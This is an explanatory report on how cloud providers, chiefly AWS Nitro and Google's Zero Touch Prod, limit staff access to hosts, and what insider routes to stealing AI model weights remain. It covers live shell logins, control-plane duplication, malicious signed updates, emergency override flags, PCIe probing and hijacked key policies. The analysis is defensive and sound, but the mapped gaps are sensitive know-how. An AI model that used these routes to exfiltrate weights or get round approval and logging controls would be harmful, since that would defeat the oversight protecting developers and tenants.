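# Removing human administrative access to cloud hosts, and the insider risk left to model weights

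## Hosts, operators and the ways to reach model weights

A cloud provider owns computers and rents them out. Its staff, called operators here, keep the machines running. On an ordinary server, that job comes with administrative access, which lets operators read and change anything on the machine, including the data of the customer, or tenant, who rents it. Some of the largest providers have removed this access from most of their staff. AWS, Amazon's cloud arm, sells servers that it says no employee can log in to. Google routes its engineers' work through reviewed tools, under the name Zero Touch Prod. The younger firms that specialise in renting out AI accelerators (GPU clouds, or neoclouds) often still give their operators administrative access.

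AI developers care about this because anyone who copies a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, can run the model. Stealing weights is attractive, according to RAND (2024), a US research organisation, because producing them takes data, research and enormous computing power, with reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief needs only enough computing power to run the weights and knowledge of the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. But developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral give up physical control of the hardware when they serve models from other companies' data centres (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026, *CloakLM*), so those companies' employees look after the machines that hold the weights.

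Here, an insider is anyone with legitimate access who misuses it, who acts under coercion or deception, or whose account an outsider has taken over. The definition is broad because a server cannot distinguish a dishonest engineer from an outsider using an honest engineer's password.

### The machine and its administrators

A host is a physical server together with its system software. On most general-purpose clouds, a program called the hypervisor divides the host into isolated virtual machines, each of which looks like a complete computer to its tenant. The hypervisor manages the memory of every virtual machine, so on ordinary hardware anyone who controls the hypervisor can read that memory.

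Bare metal means renting the whole server, with no provider hypervisor beneath the tenant's operating system. Cisco's *Navigating Neocloud Solution Brief*, a sales document for security products, presents this as the normal offer at GPU clouds and makes the tenant responsible for the operating system, the GPU drivers and the weights. The provider still owns the building, the network and the firmware. It also controls the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the server's board that lets staff remotely turn the machine on and off, update its firmware and open its console.

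On a Linux machine, the root account can read and change everything the operating system controls. Administrators have traditionally used it through an interactive shell, a live command line where a person can type any command. They usually connect over SSH, a protocol for encrypted remote login. *Design for Least Privilege*, by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues at Google, argues that this access is too broad. Most maintenance consists of a few well-defined jobs, such as installing a package, changing a configuration file or restarting a process, but an SSH session gives the user the operating system's entire interface. Someone who logs in as root to restart one process can read the memory of all the others.

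### Where the weights are readable

Before they are loaded for use, model weights are stored as files. A careful tenant encrypts the files and keeps the key in a key management service, which uses it only for accounts that its policy allows. Staff who run the disks then see encrypted data, and reading the weights at this stage requires permission to use the key.

A host has to decrypt a model's weights to run it, because it computes each answer from their actual values. Computing on data that stays encrypted would avoid this, but *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security firm Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, dismisses the technique as too immature for the scale and speed required. Ordinarily, the host decrypts the weights in its main memory, where anyone with root on the host or control of a hypervisor beneath it can read them. According to the *Security Model*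 that the AI developer Cohere publishes for its customers, an infrastructure provider "can read anything in host memory" unless confidential computing is in use.

The serving software copies the weights once, at startup, from main memory to the GPU's own memory over a connection called PCIe. They stay there, unencrypted and unchanged, for as long as the service runs. Jain and colleagues add that, for speed, popular serving software stores them in long unbroken stretches and in a predictable order, so a raw copy of the memory is enough to reconstruct the model. They propose scrambling the layout, but state that this does not protect against someone who fully controls the host's operating system, hypervisor or firmware, and an operator with root has that control.

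A large model also spans many GPUs. Fast links within a rack and networks between racks carry pieces of the model and intermediate results between machines, and the provider runs the switches. What a network engineer could read on a given link depends on whether the traffic is encrypted and whether it includes weights or only results computed from them.

Confidential computing closes several of these gaps by using hardware that keeps a workload's memory encrypted or isolated, so that the host's administrator cannot read it. Jain and colleagues say that most inference runs without it because it adds 10 to 20 per cent to latency. They note that even on NVIDIA GPUs with the feature switched on, the weights in GPU memory are unencrypted and protected by an access control. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists the people the feature should shut out, who are support teams and anyone with privileged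 access to the host, hypervisor, storage, network or data centre. These people may therefore be able to see a tenant's weights when the feature is off.

### Seven routes

RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, grouped into nine categories. They range from exploiting unpatched software to taking over the building by military force. Seven routes cover the narrower case of theft by insiders around a rented cluster.

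The simplest way for an operator to reach model weights is to log in to the running host. The operator opens a shell and copies the weights out of memory, or takes the credentials that the tenant's software uses to fetch them. In a 2024 account of how it protects its production services, Google wrote that someone with a shell can, among other things, steal credentials, change how a running program behaves and gain persistent access.

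Management interfaces are another route to the weights, and they don't require a command line on the tenant's machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish the data plane, where the tenant's work happens, from the control plane, the administrative interfaces through which someone can shut down services, duplicate them or change their security policy. An employee who cannot connect to a virtual machine may still be able to duplicate it, and if its disk is unencrypted, the copy contains the same weights. The baseboard management controller (BMC) is also a management interface, but it works below the operating system.

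A host that accepts no logins still receives code and firmware updates, which people write, review, sign and install. Someone who can slip a change through this release process can make the host itself send the weights out. As a provider removes logins, the security of the weights depends more on this process. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the build environment "an extremely fruitful target" for this reason, even when confidential computing protects the running workload. Google uses software to prevent staff from changing source code, running programs or configuring jobs in its production environment without peer review, but early-stage work and experiments without sensitive data may run outside this rule.

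Technicians have physical access to machines because they open them for repair. A technician could carry a drive out of the building, or use a probe on the PCIe connection to read the weights in transit. NVIDIA lists physical attacks among the threats its confidential computing does not protect against.

A stolen staff account gives an attacker no more access than its owner has, so limits on honest employees also limit anyone who phishes them.

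The tenant's own administrators are the route to model weights that cloud security marketing tends to omit. Pattern Labs and Anthropic work through an example on AWS in which an attacker takes over the model owner's administrator account. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in storage and the key that protects them, edits the key's policy to give the account permission to decrypt, and decrypts the weights. No provider employee takes part, so no control on the provider's own staff would have stopped the attack.

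Finally, the provider itself can ship a new version without a restriction it designed, either for its own reasons or because a government orders it to. RAND's list of supply-chain attacks includes cases where a state compels a supplier by law or reaches a secret agreement with one. Rules that require two employees to agree do not help much here, because both would be following instructions.

Attackers can use bribery, extortion or planted job candidates to get a person onto one of these routes. These methods are easier than they sound. RAND observes that a recruiter need not reveal who is asking and can invent a purpose that suits the employee's convictions, such as promoting transparency when the employee thinks the company is too secretive. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how feasible many attacks are, but generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

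### No login, approved login, logged login

Providers describe quite different arrangements with similar words ("restricted", "controlled", "audited"), and the differences decide who can use the live-login route.

The strictest arrangement is a host with no login. AWS says its Nitro servers have "no mechanism for any system or person to log in", and that maintenance staff can use only a limited set of logged administrative commands, none of which gives access to customer data. This is the company's description of its own design. AWS also admits that its engineers cannot debug some rare faults in place and have to work with the customer to reproduce them on separate, non-production hardware. This makes the description more believable, because engineers who could always debug in place would still have a way in.

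Under the second arrangement, the login exists, but software blocks it until another authorized person approves. This is called multi-party authorization, and it is meant to end unilateral access, which one person can obtain without anyone else's approval. Much depends on what the second person approves. Google sends most work through what it calls safe proxies, tools that run commands on an engineer's behalf and can hold a risky command until a colleague has approved that particular command. A few teams that work on low-level infrastructure can still get a whole shell session after approval, which means the approver agrees to the session without seeing the commands the engineer will run.

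Approval can fail even when the software works perfectly. Barrett and colleagues describe an engineer who does not feel able to refuse a manager, or a requester standing at the desk, and they conclude that without a real freedom to say no the system "is of little value". They also point out that in a large company the requester and the approver usually work on the same kind of centrally managed computer, so an attacker who can break into one can probably break into the other and approve the request alone. They propose requiring a further confirmation from a hardened phone, though by itself that does nothing against a dishonest employee.

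Approval systems also break down, and repairing them requires break-glass access, an emergency way in for when the normal tools fail. Google permits unilateral shell access only to recover from a lockout. It stores the keys for this offline on tamper-resistant hardware and keeps a full transcript of the session.

The loosest of the three arrangements lets the operator log in alone and keeps a record. These logs are useful because colleagues who review them know the work well enough to notice when someone keeps opening a resource they don't need, and a central team can connect odd events across departments. But interactive sessions are hard to record well. Barrett and colleagues write that a knowledgeable insider can "trivially bypass" many tools that capture sessions, such as those that save the command history, and that even a complete transcript can be hard to interpret. Google feeds logged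 commands into detection systems but calls detection "inherently reactive".

### A terabyte in 13 minutes

How much that weakness matters depends on how long a theft takes. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte. The largest models of 2025 had between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic. The file is one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, and a link that carries 10 gigabits per second moves it in 800 seconds, about 13 minutes. A model three times the size takes 40 minutes, and a link ten times as fast moves the trillion-parameter model in 80 seconds. Real transfers run somewhat slower than the link's nominal speed, and the connection out of the building may be slower than the one inside it, but the order of magnitude holds.

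A control that only detects theft can stop it only if, within that time, the alert fires, a person reads and believes it, and somebody with the authority to cut the connection does so, possibly at four in the morning. If any of these steps takes a quarter of an hour, the weights are gone and the log can only serve as evidence for a prosecution. The prospect of prosecution has some value as a deterrent, mostly against people who expect to stay in the country.

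Time limits on access also do little to protect the weights. Just-in-time access, which a provider grants on request and withdraws after a set period, reduces the number of people who have access at any given moment. Google says its temporary grants typically last less than a day, but at 800 seconds a copy, an hour is enough for four copies and a day for more than a hundred. The protection comes almost entirely from requiring approval and limiting what each grant allows.

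The size of frontier weights can also help defenders. RAND argues that because the weights run to terabytes, unauthorized copying is easier to monitor or prevent than the theft of something small, like an architecture that an engineer can memorize. One preventive measure is a hard cap on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Limiting the outgoing connection to 3 megabits per second would stretch the one-terabyte copy to about a month, which gives defenders a chance to detect it. RAND reports a heated debate over such caps among its experts. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly free of side effects, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Part of the difficulty is that every new server that joins a service has to load the whole model, so terabyte transfers inside the data centre are routine. A cap can therefore only sit at an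 outer boundary, and it does not stop a technician from carrying out a drive.

### Alone, or with one accomplice

This suggests asking, for every provider and design, who could copy the weights acting alone and who could do it with one accomplice.

An accomplice may be unwitting, such as an approver who accepts a colleague's request without reading it or whose computer the attacker already controls. If on-call staff can log in to a host as root while a system records their sessions, everyone on the rota could copy the weights alone, so the useful measure is the number of people on it. If each session needs approval, only the few people with emergency keys could copy the weights alone through a login, but anyone else who can request a session could do so with an approver who grants the request. If the provider removes the login altogether, the most likely pair on its staff becomes the author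 of a software change and its reviewer, and technicians with physical access to the machine need separate controls. Under all of these arrangements, a tenant administrator who can edit the policy on the decryption key can still copy the weights alone, unless the tenant requires a second person to approve changes to that policy.

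## AWS Nitro: servers with no login for staff

Nitro is the hardware and software beneath EC2, the AWS service that rents out servers. AWS launched Nitro in 2017 and says it powers every EC2 instance (a rented virtual machine or whole server) launched since early 2018. Liguori, an AWS vice-president who works on EC2, says in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* that Nitro has no equivalent of a root user.

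Removing staff logins is easy, but something else then has to do the work staff used them for, such as starting and stopping virtual machines, attaching disks, updating firmware and collecting logs.

### Where the administrator's work went

AWS moved this work onto Nitro Cards, small computers inside the server with their own processors and firmware. They plug into the main board, which holds the processors and memory that tenants use. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, the cards handle everything that involves the outside world, including network traffic, disks and management commands. They also encrypt and decrypt disk and network traffic. The keys exist in readable form only in the cards' memory, where neither AWS staff nor software on the main processors can reach them.

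The Nitro Controller card is the only gateway between the server and the AWS systems that manage it, and it must start securely before anything else can start. Code fixed into its chip checks the next piece of firmware, which checks the one after it, and so on. A trusted platform module (TPM), a chip that stores keys, releases the keys to the rest of the startup data only after the checks succeed. If anything has changed, the data stays encrypted and AWS takes the server out of service.

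Meanwhile, the Nitro Security Chip on the main board keeps the main processors and the BMC from running. The Controller verifies the main board's firmware, including the BMC's, before telling the chip to let the processors and BMC start. Once the server is running, the chip intercepts attempts to rewrite firmware so that the Controller can validate them. The chip also sits between the BMC and the main processors, which lets AWS firewall that connection.

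The hypervisor starts last, when the main board boots from a signed copy that the Controller presents as a read-only drive. It divides the processors and memory between virtual machines and assigns devices to them. AWS built it without a shell, network stack, device drivers or general-purpose file system. AWS argues that even an attacker who broke in through a bug would find no tools there and no network connection.

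### Stopping a virtual machine without a shell

An operator who needs to stop a hung virtual machine on an ordinary host might log in as root and kill its process.

On Nitro, the operator first needs a bearer token, a digital pass that determines which commands its holder may issue and to which machines. *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), the French edition of a review that the security firm NCC Group wrote for AWS, describes this step. The tokens expire quickly, and a quota limits how many machines an operator can affect in a given period.

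The request goes through the control plane, the AWS services that manage EC2, to the Nitro Controller in the affected server. The server checks that the request is genuine and permitted, even if earlier systems have already done so. The Controller then sends a stop command to the hypervisor over a private channel, and the hypervisor stops the virtual machine and returns the result.

AWS logs every request, including those it refuses. According to AWS's *Passive communications design*, the Controller only answers calls, so the control plane requests the logs from it at intervals. If the Controller tried to open an outgoing connection, AWS would treat it as a sign of a bug or a break-in. Monitoring software checks the logs for suspicious patterns and alerts a person. Redford and Kuan report that AWS's internal red team, which plays the attacker, regularly tests this monitoring.

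The operator cannot enter a command of their own choosing at any stage. The design also rules out custom patches for a single machine, moving a tenant's data to another machine, unlogged activity, and emergency procedures that bypass security controls. Nitro therefore has no counterpart to the offline keys that Google keeps for lockouts.

A malicious operator could still stop virtual machines until the quota ran out. Redford and Kuan compare the damage to a small hardware failure, which AWS has to plan for anyway. The tenant's service would go down, but the operator would not get the weights.

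This protection depends on what the permitted commands do. A single command that saved a crashed virtual machine's memory to a file for engineers to study would give them the weights. AWS says that none of its commands gives access to customer data, but tenants cannot check this because the full description of the commands is internal. It therefore matters that someone outside AWS has checked that description.

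### What NCC Group checked

AWS hired NCC Group, a British cybersecurity consultancy, in the last quarter of 2022, and the work continued into early 2023. Redford (2023) announced the result in *Public Report* on 3 May.

The reviewers assessed seven claims that AWS makes about Nitro hosts in production. AWS claims its employees cannot log in to a host, and no administrative command can reach customer content on it. It says employees cannot read the server's own drives, encrypted EBS volumes (disks that AWS rents out over the network) or encrypted network traffic. It also says every administrative command requires authentication and authorization, and every use is logged. Finally, it says hosts run only tested and signed software from an authorized deployment service, so no employee can put code on a host directly.

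Redford and Kuan concluded that Nitro's architecture fully supports all seven claims. In the English edition, which Liguori quotes, NCC found that "as a matter of design" there were "no gaps" in the system that would compromise them.

NCC's reviewers interviewed senior Nitro engineers, including the lead engineer, read design documents and watched shared screens. They ran no practical tests and did not examine in depth how AWS had built any component. They did not assess the hypervisor, the cards, the software on the cards, EC2's management services in general or physical security. They state that NCC cannot vouch for the accuracy of what AWS told them or for whether the real system matches the design. They read the internal documents on an AWS system and took no copies. AWS had blacked out parts of the one describing the Nitro Pipeline, the software that distributes updates (Redford and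 Kuan, 2023, *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs*, German edition).

A review like this can catch a flaw in the design, such as a command that exposes memory or an emergency login that AWS's marketing staff did not know about. To hide one, several senior engineers would have had to mislead consultants who were asking about exactly that. The review is therefore decent evidence that AWS did not design a login into Nitro. NCC did not look for bugs in the code, so the review can't show that there are none. Redford and Kuan also explicitly exclude future technical changes and future departures from policy, whether voluntary or forced, so a government order to weaken Nitro falls outside their findings.

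Their argument about signed software is weaker than the rest. They say that AWS's procedures would stop even a malicious Nitro developer from slipping unauthorized functions into the system, and that everyone with authority has incentives to prevent this. The point about incentives is reasonable for a company, but it doesn't help much with an engineer who is being bribed or blackmailed, because bribes and threats change the engineer's incentives.

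For some of the code, AWS has since offered much stronger evidence than an interview. In 2026 it launched the Nitro Isolation Engine, which keeps virtual machines apart, with 330,000 lines of machine-checked mathematical proof, according to Wilson (2026), in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*. Wilson, an AWS vice-president, says the proofs rule out memory errors and unauthorized flows of information between virtual machines. But AWS produced the proofs itself, and they cannot stop it from installing different code later.

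### The promise in the contract

AWS has also written its restrictions on operator access into its service terms, which Wilson describes as "legally binding". The terms give customers a legal claim if AWS quietly removes the restrictions, and they make removal more embarrassing and expensive. They cannot physically stop anyone from copying weights.

A customer would first have to find out, which would be difficult. Under AWS's terms, updated in May 2026, EC2 customers waive any right of physical access to its servers, so they cannot send someone to inspect them. The terms differ for Outposts, which are AWS servers installed in the customer's own building. The customer is responsible for physical security there, and any AWS commitment that depends on AWS controlling the building does not apply.

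### Faults that nobody can debug in place

The main drawback AWS admits is that its engineers have to reproduce rare faults on separate hardware, at the customer's request, to debug them. AWS calls this less convenient than debugging in place but considers it the better trade-off. It also says the arrangement forces it to test more thoroughly before release, since it cannot count on fixing problems afterwards.

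A fault that occurs only under a particular load or on one slightly defective machine may never appear on the debugging hardware. Reproducing a fault also requires the customer's help. A customer protecting a model's weights could probably substitute random numbers for the test, since a crash doesn't usually depend on the exact values, but someone has to set that up while the service is malfunctioning.

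For most faults, replacing the machine is simpler than repairing it. The service terms allow AWS to terminate or replace a customer's EC2 resources after a failure, and Redford and Kuan note that AWS can return a Nitro component to its original secure state. Replacement works well when a provider has plenty of identical servers, but it is more disruptive for a tenant whose job runs across hundreds of GPUs at once. How often this happens depends on how often GPU servers fail.

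### GPUs, Trainium and bare metal

AWS rents out servers with accelerators it designs, such as Trainium, and with GPUs from other companies. On a virtualised server, the Nitro Hypervisor assigns these devices to a tenant's virtual machine and handles recovery from some hardware errors. In April 2024, AWS was already promoting Nitro as the way to secure generative AI data (AWSInsider, 2024). AWS now states that its operators have no mechanism to access data that customers send to a GPU or machine learning accelerator. In his 2026 slides, Wilson says the design enforces confidentiality across AI accelerators, and that inference must happen without exposing model weights to operators.

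As with ordinary servers, if nobody at AWS can log in to the host, nobody there can use it to read the accelerator's memory. Confidential GPUs add protection in the accelerator itself that does not rely on the host. The no-login claim has less outside support for accelerators than for ordinary servers. None of the seven claims that NCC assessed mentions accelerators, although the claim that staff cannot log in covers any Nitro host. AWS says its Nitro Cards encrypt traffic between servers on its private network, but the same document does not mention the direct links between accelerators.

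On bare-metal instances, AWS removes the hypervisor and gives the tenant the whole main board. AWS can do this because the Nitro cards already handle the disks, the network and management. The Controller starts, stops and resets the server through its private connection to the BMC and the Security Chip. The chip also stops the tenant from altering the firmware, so one tenant can't leave tampered firmware for the next.

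On a plain rented server, the provider's staff can log in to the BMC directly, but AWS says that on Nitro's bare metal its staff have to go through the Controller and its fixed set of commands.

### What AWS staff could still do

Without a login, the obvious way for an AWS employee to reach a tenant's weights is to change Nitro's software. AWS's *Change management for the Nitro System* describes the controls on such changes. At least one other engineer or stakeholder reviews each change, as does an engineer with long EC2 experience from a group AWS calls Bar Raisers. The change must then pass automated checks that nobody can bypass. Only the automated pipeline can use the key that signs finished software, and it logs each use. A separate system installs the software in waves across AWS's data centres.

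A dishonest Nitro developer would therefore have to recruit or fool two reviewers. Fooling them seems more likely, because a change that looks like an honest mistake needs no accomplice and can be passed off as one if caught. The people who maintain the pipeline may be better placed to slip in a malicious change than those who submit code to it, and AWS blacked out part of the pipeline document it gave NCC.

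Nitro's smooth updates could help such a thief. AWS can replace the hypervisor and the cards' firmware with almost no noticeable effect on tenants' running machines, so a malicious version could arrive while the weights were in memory, and the tenant would probably notice nothing. The thief would still have to get the weights out. The hypervisor is a poor place to do this from because it has no network connection and AWS raises an alarm if it tries to initiate contact with the cards. The cards are a better target because they are on the network and decrypt the tenant's disk traffic, which can include the weights on their way into memory. A tenant can protect the weights from the cards by encrypting the files itself and decrypting them only inside the instance, but the weights would still be readable in main memory, which the hypervisor controls.

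Weights are also stored outside the host. Customers can still choose unencrypted EBS volumes, which NCC's finding does not cover. The security of encrypted files depends on the service that holds the keys. AWS says that it runs its key management service, KMS, and its managed container service, EKS, without operator access to customer content. It later hired NCC to review the architecture of EKS and says that NCC affirmed its claims there too. A tenant who stores weights in a service that does allow operator access can encrypt them with a key from KMS, but then has to trust KMS.

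Technicians still enter the data centers. A technician who steals a server's drive gets only encrypted data, because the key stays on a Nitro Card. Probing the PCIe connection of a running server is a more serious threat. Wilson lists physical attacks among the threats the Security Chip protects against, but the chip guards firmware and has no obvious way to stop a probe. NCC excluded attackers with physical access from its review, so protection against probing depends on AWS's control of its buildings and any encryption the accelerator provides.

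### Images that shut out the tenant's own administrators

By default, Nitro does not stop the tenant's own staff from logging in to their instances and reading the weights. AWS first addressed this in 2020 with Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated compartments inside an instance and have no SSH or persistent storage. A session at the company's *AWS re:Invent 2025* conference presented a newer feature, EC2 instance attestation, which brings similar protections to instances with GPUs and AI accelerators. According to AWS (2025), customers could already remove their own administrators' access from an instance but could not verify that a particular instance had that configuration.

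The new feature relies on Attestable AMIs. An AMI, or Amazon Machine Image, is the template from which an instance starts. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* advises tenants to build an image with no interactive access, only trusted software, a firewall inside the instance and read-only storage. Access should be possible only through logged commands that require authorization. The build process then calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the image changes, including its applications and startup code. AWS's *Attestable AMIs* describes this hash as the reference that the tenant keeps.

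When an instance starts, NitroTPM, the TPM that Nitro provides to it, records hashes of the startup software. That software contains further hashes and loads only programs that match them, so one recorded value can identify all the code the instance will run, according to AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents*. AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation* explains that the tenant can obtain a document with the recorded values and compare them with the reference values.

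AWS tells customers to edit the policy on the KMS key that protects their data, such as model weights, so that KMS accepts a request only if it includes an attestation document whose values match the reference values. An administrator who starts an ordinary instance with a login therefore can't get the key to decrypt the weights.

The check covers only the state in which the instance started. A change made after launch affects the values only if it persists and the instance restarts. An attacker who exploited a bug in the serving software while it was running would not alter them, which is one reason for the firewall and the small list of trusted programs. The values that AWS tells customers to check also describe the tenant's own image, not the firmware on the Nitro Cards, so the tenant still has to trust AWS about that firmware.

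The tenant's insider risk also shifts to the people who control the key policy, the image and the signing keys. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's example, an attack through a hijacked administrator account succeeds because the attacker can edit the key's policy. An administrator with that permission could delete the new condition or add another image's fingerprint. Someone on the build team could put a hidden login into the approved image before anyone calculates its fingerprint. AWS also offers a looser check, based on which signing keys the instance accepts at startup, and anyone who holds such a key could sign their own image and pass the check. The tenant has to require a second person's approval for changes to the policy or image and for use of the signing key, much as AWS does for its own firmware.

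## Google: access through reviewed commands and a second approver

Google has kept some staff access to its servers but narrowed it under a principle it calls Zero Touch Prod ("prod" means production, the live systems that serve customers). Every change to production must come from automation, pass a software check in advance, or go through an emergency mechanism that leaves a record. Google enforces the principle on its employees' accounts through controls it calls No Persons, or NoPe.

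The public account of these controls comes from Google itself. Google last updated its main paper on them in June 2024 and warns that its policies may change. The controls matter to tenants because Google counts customers' virtual machines among the services on its shared infrastructure, alongside Gmail's servers and its own databases. Borg, Google's cluster manager, assigns all of these to machines.

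### Outages as a reason to remove access

Google justifies Zero Touch Prod largely on reliability grounds. In *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, which includes Barrett and colleagues' chapter, Google estimates that the approach could have prevented or mitigated about 13 per cent of the outages it evaluated.

*Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019), a conference talk by two Google engineers, explains where the figure came from. Google set criteria for the kinds of outage the project could affect, applied them to a sample of its written post-mortems and extrapolated to the rest. The slide gives 13 per cent of outages "in scope", which may be a smaller share of all outages than the book's wording suggests. Neither source gives the sample size. The estimate is therefore rough, but the mistakes behind it are ordinary, such as a typo in a cluster's name or a command pasted into the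 wrong window. Czapiński and Wolafka also say that avoided outages saved significantly more than the system cost to adopt.

They also calculate how the risk grows with staff numbers. A healthy on-call rota takes 14 people, so 100 services need 1,400. If each person has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a major outage, the chance of at least one outage is less than 1.4 per cent for a team of 14 and above 75 per cent for 1,400 people. The same arithmetic applies to theft. If one engineer in 2,000 would take a bribe, a group of 1,400 has about a 50 per cent chance of including at least one who would.

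Outages happen far more often than known thefts by staff, so providers have a commercial reason to pay for controls that prevent outages and also stop thieves.

### One engineer's request

Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, have traditionally been members of their services' production roles, the identities under which programs run. On Borg, a role's members can read, change and delete the data it owns and run code with its authority, so a permanent member can copy the service's data at any time.

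Under the newer controls, an engineer who needs to stop a misbehaving job types the usual command with the address of a safe proxy in front of it. Google's book describes one such proxy, the Tool Proxy, which runs command-line tools on behalf of staff. It logs the request and checks a policy, a short configuration file that defines who may run which tool. In the book's example, members of an administrators' group may use Borg's command-line tool only after someone from a group of leads approves the command. The proxy waits for that approval, then runs the command and returns the output. The server rejects administrative commands that arrive any other way, except in emergencies.

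The engineer also has to give a reason. For sensitive enough services, the reason must refer to an ongoing production emergency. Barrett and colleagues say Google attaches a structured reference to such events, like a bug or ticket number, because software can check it. For example, if a support worker opens a customer's payment details, the software can confirm that the ticket is for that customer.

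Harmless commands, such as listing how much computing power a job uses, run without approval. Google's security and reliability organisations decide which commands count as risky, including any that read or delete data. Copying a tenant's weights through a proxy should therefore require an accomplice, unless someone has classed a command that exposes data as harmless.

Google acknowledges that the policy files are an obvious place for errors and supplies templates to reduce them. The book's example lets an administrator run any Borg command with any parameters once a lead agrees, so the protection depends on the lead reading the request. An attacker might also take over the proxy. Google says the proxy has no high privileges of its own, since it runs each request under the caller's identity, but an attacker who controlled it could presumably still alter a command after the lead had approved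 it.

Proxies can also limit how fast anyone reads data, which Czapiński and Wolafka present as a defence against bulk copying. For model weights, the limit would have to apply to bytes rather than requests, because one request for a very large file is enough to copy them.

When the proxy can't do the job, the engineer can ask for access on demand. Google lists the engineer as an eligible member of the production role, but the engineer has none of the role's powers until another authorized person approves a temporary membership, typically for less than a day. During that time the engineer has all the role's powers, including running code and reading data. As with an approved shell session, the approver cannot see in advance which commands the engineer will run.

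Google says that safe proxies have largely removed the need for these grants. For its most sensitive roles they are "exceedingly rare", and each one leads to a manual audit. The audit is partly meant to find out which tool was missing, so that the next engineer with the same problem won't need a grant.

### How Google cut back SSH

Google once administered its machines over SSH. Borg made this unnecessary for most staff, but Google kept shell access because engineers needed it for debugging and used it to learn how the layers of the system fit together. Google also wanted a way in if its higher-level tools failed in a disaster.

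Google started by monitoring SSH use. A central system, HIBA (Host Identity Based Authorization), enforces rules on who may connect, and the target machine and a central proxy both log each attempt. Anyone with a shell could still copy data, and Google acknowledges that a user can evade the software that scans the logged commands.

Google then removed shells on production machines from most staff, but left them on test machines that run no production services. It gave narrow APIs, each with a few fixed functions, to teams that ran the same few commands from a playbook or collected data in a predictable format. Google prefers these APIs because they are the safest option and the easiest to audit. Someone whose API can only restart a process cannot use it to copy memory, even if an approver is willing to allow it.

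Other teams can't predict which commands they will need. For them, Google installed a program that runs arbitrary commands but accepts them only from a proxy operated by a security team. The proxy can check a command's arguments and justification and can require a colleague's approval. If a machine fails in a way that no playbook covers, an engineer can run whatever debugging commands a colleague approves. Two people working together might therefore be able to copy weights from a machine, unless the security team's rules block the command even when a colleague approves it.

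A few low-level infrastructure teams keep an approved shell for the most complex faults. Site reliability engineers can also get a shell in an emergency if they give a business justification and receive approval. Google keeps complete transcripts of these emergency sessions.

### The lockout exception

Google lets someone open a shell alone only during a lockout. This exception also applies to services with the strictest settings, where even emergency access otherwise needs approval. Google generates the offline keys for lockouts through a separate, auditable process and logs a transcript whenever someone uses them.

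A past outage shows why Google wants such a route. Google's *Emergency Response* describes a configuration change that sent a whole fleet of systems into a crash loop. Many internal tools failed too because they depend on Google's own services, and some on-call engineers thought the corporate network was down. They moved to panic rooms, which are secure rooms with backup access to production. Approval software could easily fail in an outage like that.

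Barrett and colleagues recommend giving emergency access only to the reliability team, monitoring every use closely and testing the mechanism regularly. They also want emergency access that bypasses Google's checks on users and devices to work only from panic rooms. But Google's paper does not say how many people can fetch the offline keys or whether fetching them takes two people. Anyone who can fetch them alone could read a host's memory alone. The transcript would identify the thief, but probably only after the weights had been stolen.

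Google seems to have allowed broader emergency access in the past. In a 2019 talk, Czapiński and Wolafka said that if the approval service failed, an engineer could ask to proceed alone and give a justification, which would probably alert security staff. If a proxy failed, the engineer could request temporary membership of the production groups. By 2024, Google had ruled out unilateral access to its most critical services except during a lockout, but it did not promise this for every service.

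### Checking code before it runs

Limiting shell access achieves little if an engineer can start a program that reads a service's data. Google addresses this with an automatic check at deployment. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* (May 2024) explains how this check, abbreviated BAB, works.

At least one engineer other than the author must approve a change to the source code. A build system, isolated from the staff who use it, then turns the code into a program and signs a certificate listing its sources. When someone submits the program to Borg, the central controller checks with BAB whether it meets the policy for that service, which by default requires reviewed code and settings. Borg starts the program only if it passes, and then issues the credentials that prove its identity to other services. An unreviewed program therefore never gets the identity it would need to open the data,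 even if the person deploying it has permission to deploy. Changing the policy also requires a review.

A dishonest author of a change at Google needs to recruit or fool at least one reviewer, compared with two for a change to AWS's Nitro. Google may require more reviewers for particular systems, but its stated minimum is one.

The check also has an emergency override that lets a developer run unreviewed code during an outage by setting a flag. The developer must submit a justification, and BAB records a snapshot of the code and notifies both Google's central security team and the team that owns the service. Google mentions no second approver for this step. Unless a service has stricter settings, one engineer authorized to deploy it could apparently use the flag to run a program of their choice, which would already be running when the security team was notified.

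Other gaps are smaller. Google often doesn't have the same review controls over every change that outside developers make to the open-source code it imports. It also makes exceptions for work that is poorly suited to human review, including the iterative development of machine learning code. It says that alternative controls compensate but doesn't describe them. The machine learning exception probably matters more for Google's own models than for its tenants' models, because Google's policies require BAB for any service identity with access to user data.

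Czapiński and Wolafka point out that even when review works, an engineer could return a service to an old version with a known security hole, since every line of that version may have passed review years ago. Their remedy is to put such changes behind safe proxies and a second approver as well. BAB also checks running jobs against current policies at least once a day and notifies the service's owners of violations, but a thief could use the hole within a day.

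Lees and Chuvakin (2025), in *How Google Does It*, say that Google still applies the check on a system that launches more than 4 billion containers (packaged programs) a week. Google first ran its policies in a mode that only reported violations, and its operations team spent more time fixing problems than preventing them. New projects now typically start with enforcement switched on.

### Technicians at the rack

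Software rules on logins and commands do not stop technicians from opening a case or plugging in a device. Google has separate controls for the area within reach of the machines, which it calls the physical-to-logical space.

According to a paper it updated in May 2024, Google removes or disables exposed ports on its servers and locks the remaining ones in firmware. It also locks down the management controllers, encrypts stored data and monitors drives for tampering. In some cases it encloses whole racks. Farag and Plybon (2023) say in *Building core strength* that staff can open these enclosures only with a valid business reason that expires after a set time. Google calls this task-based access control.

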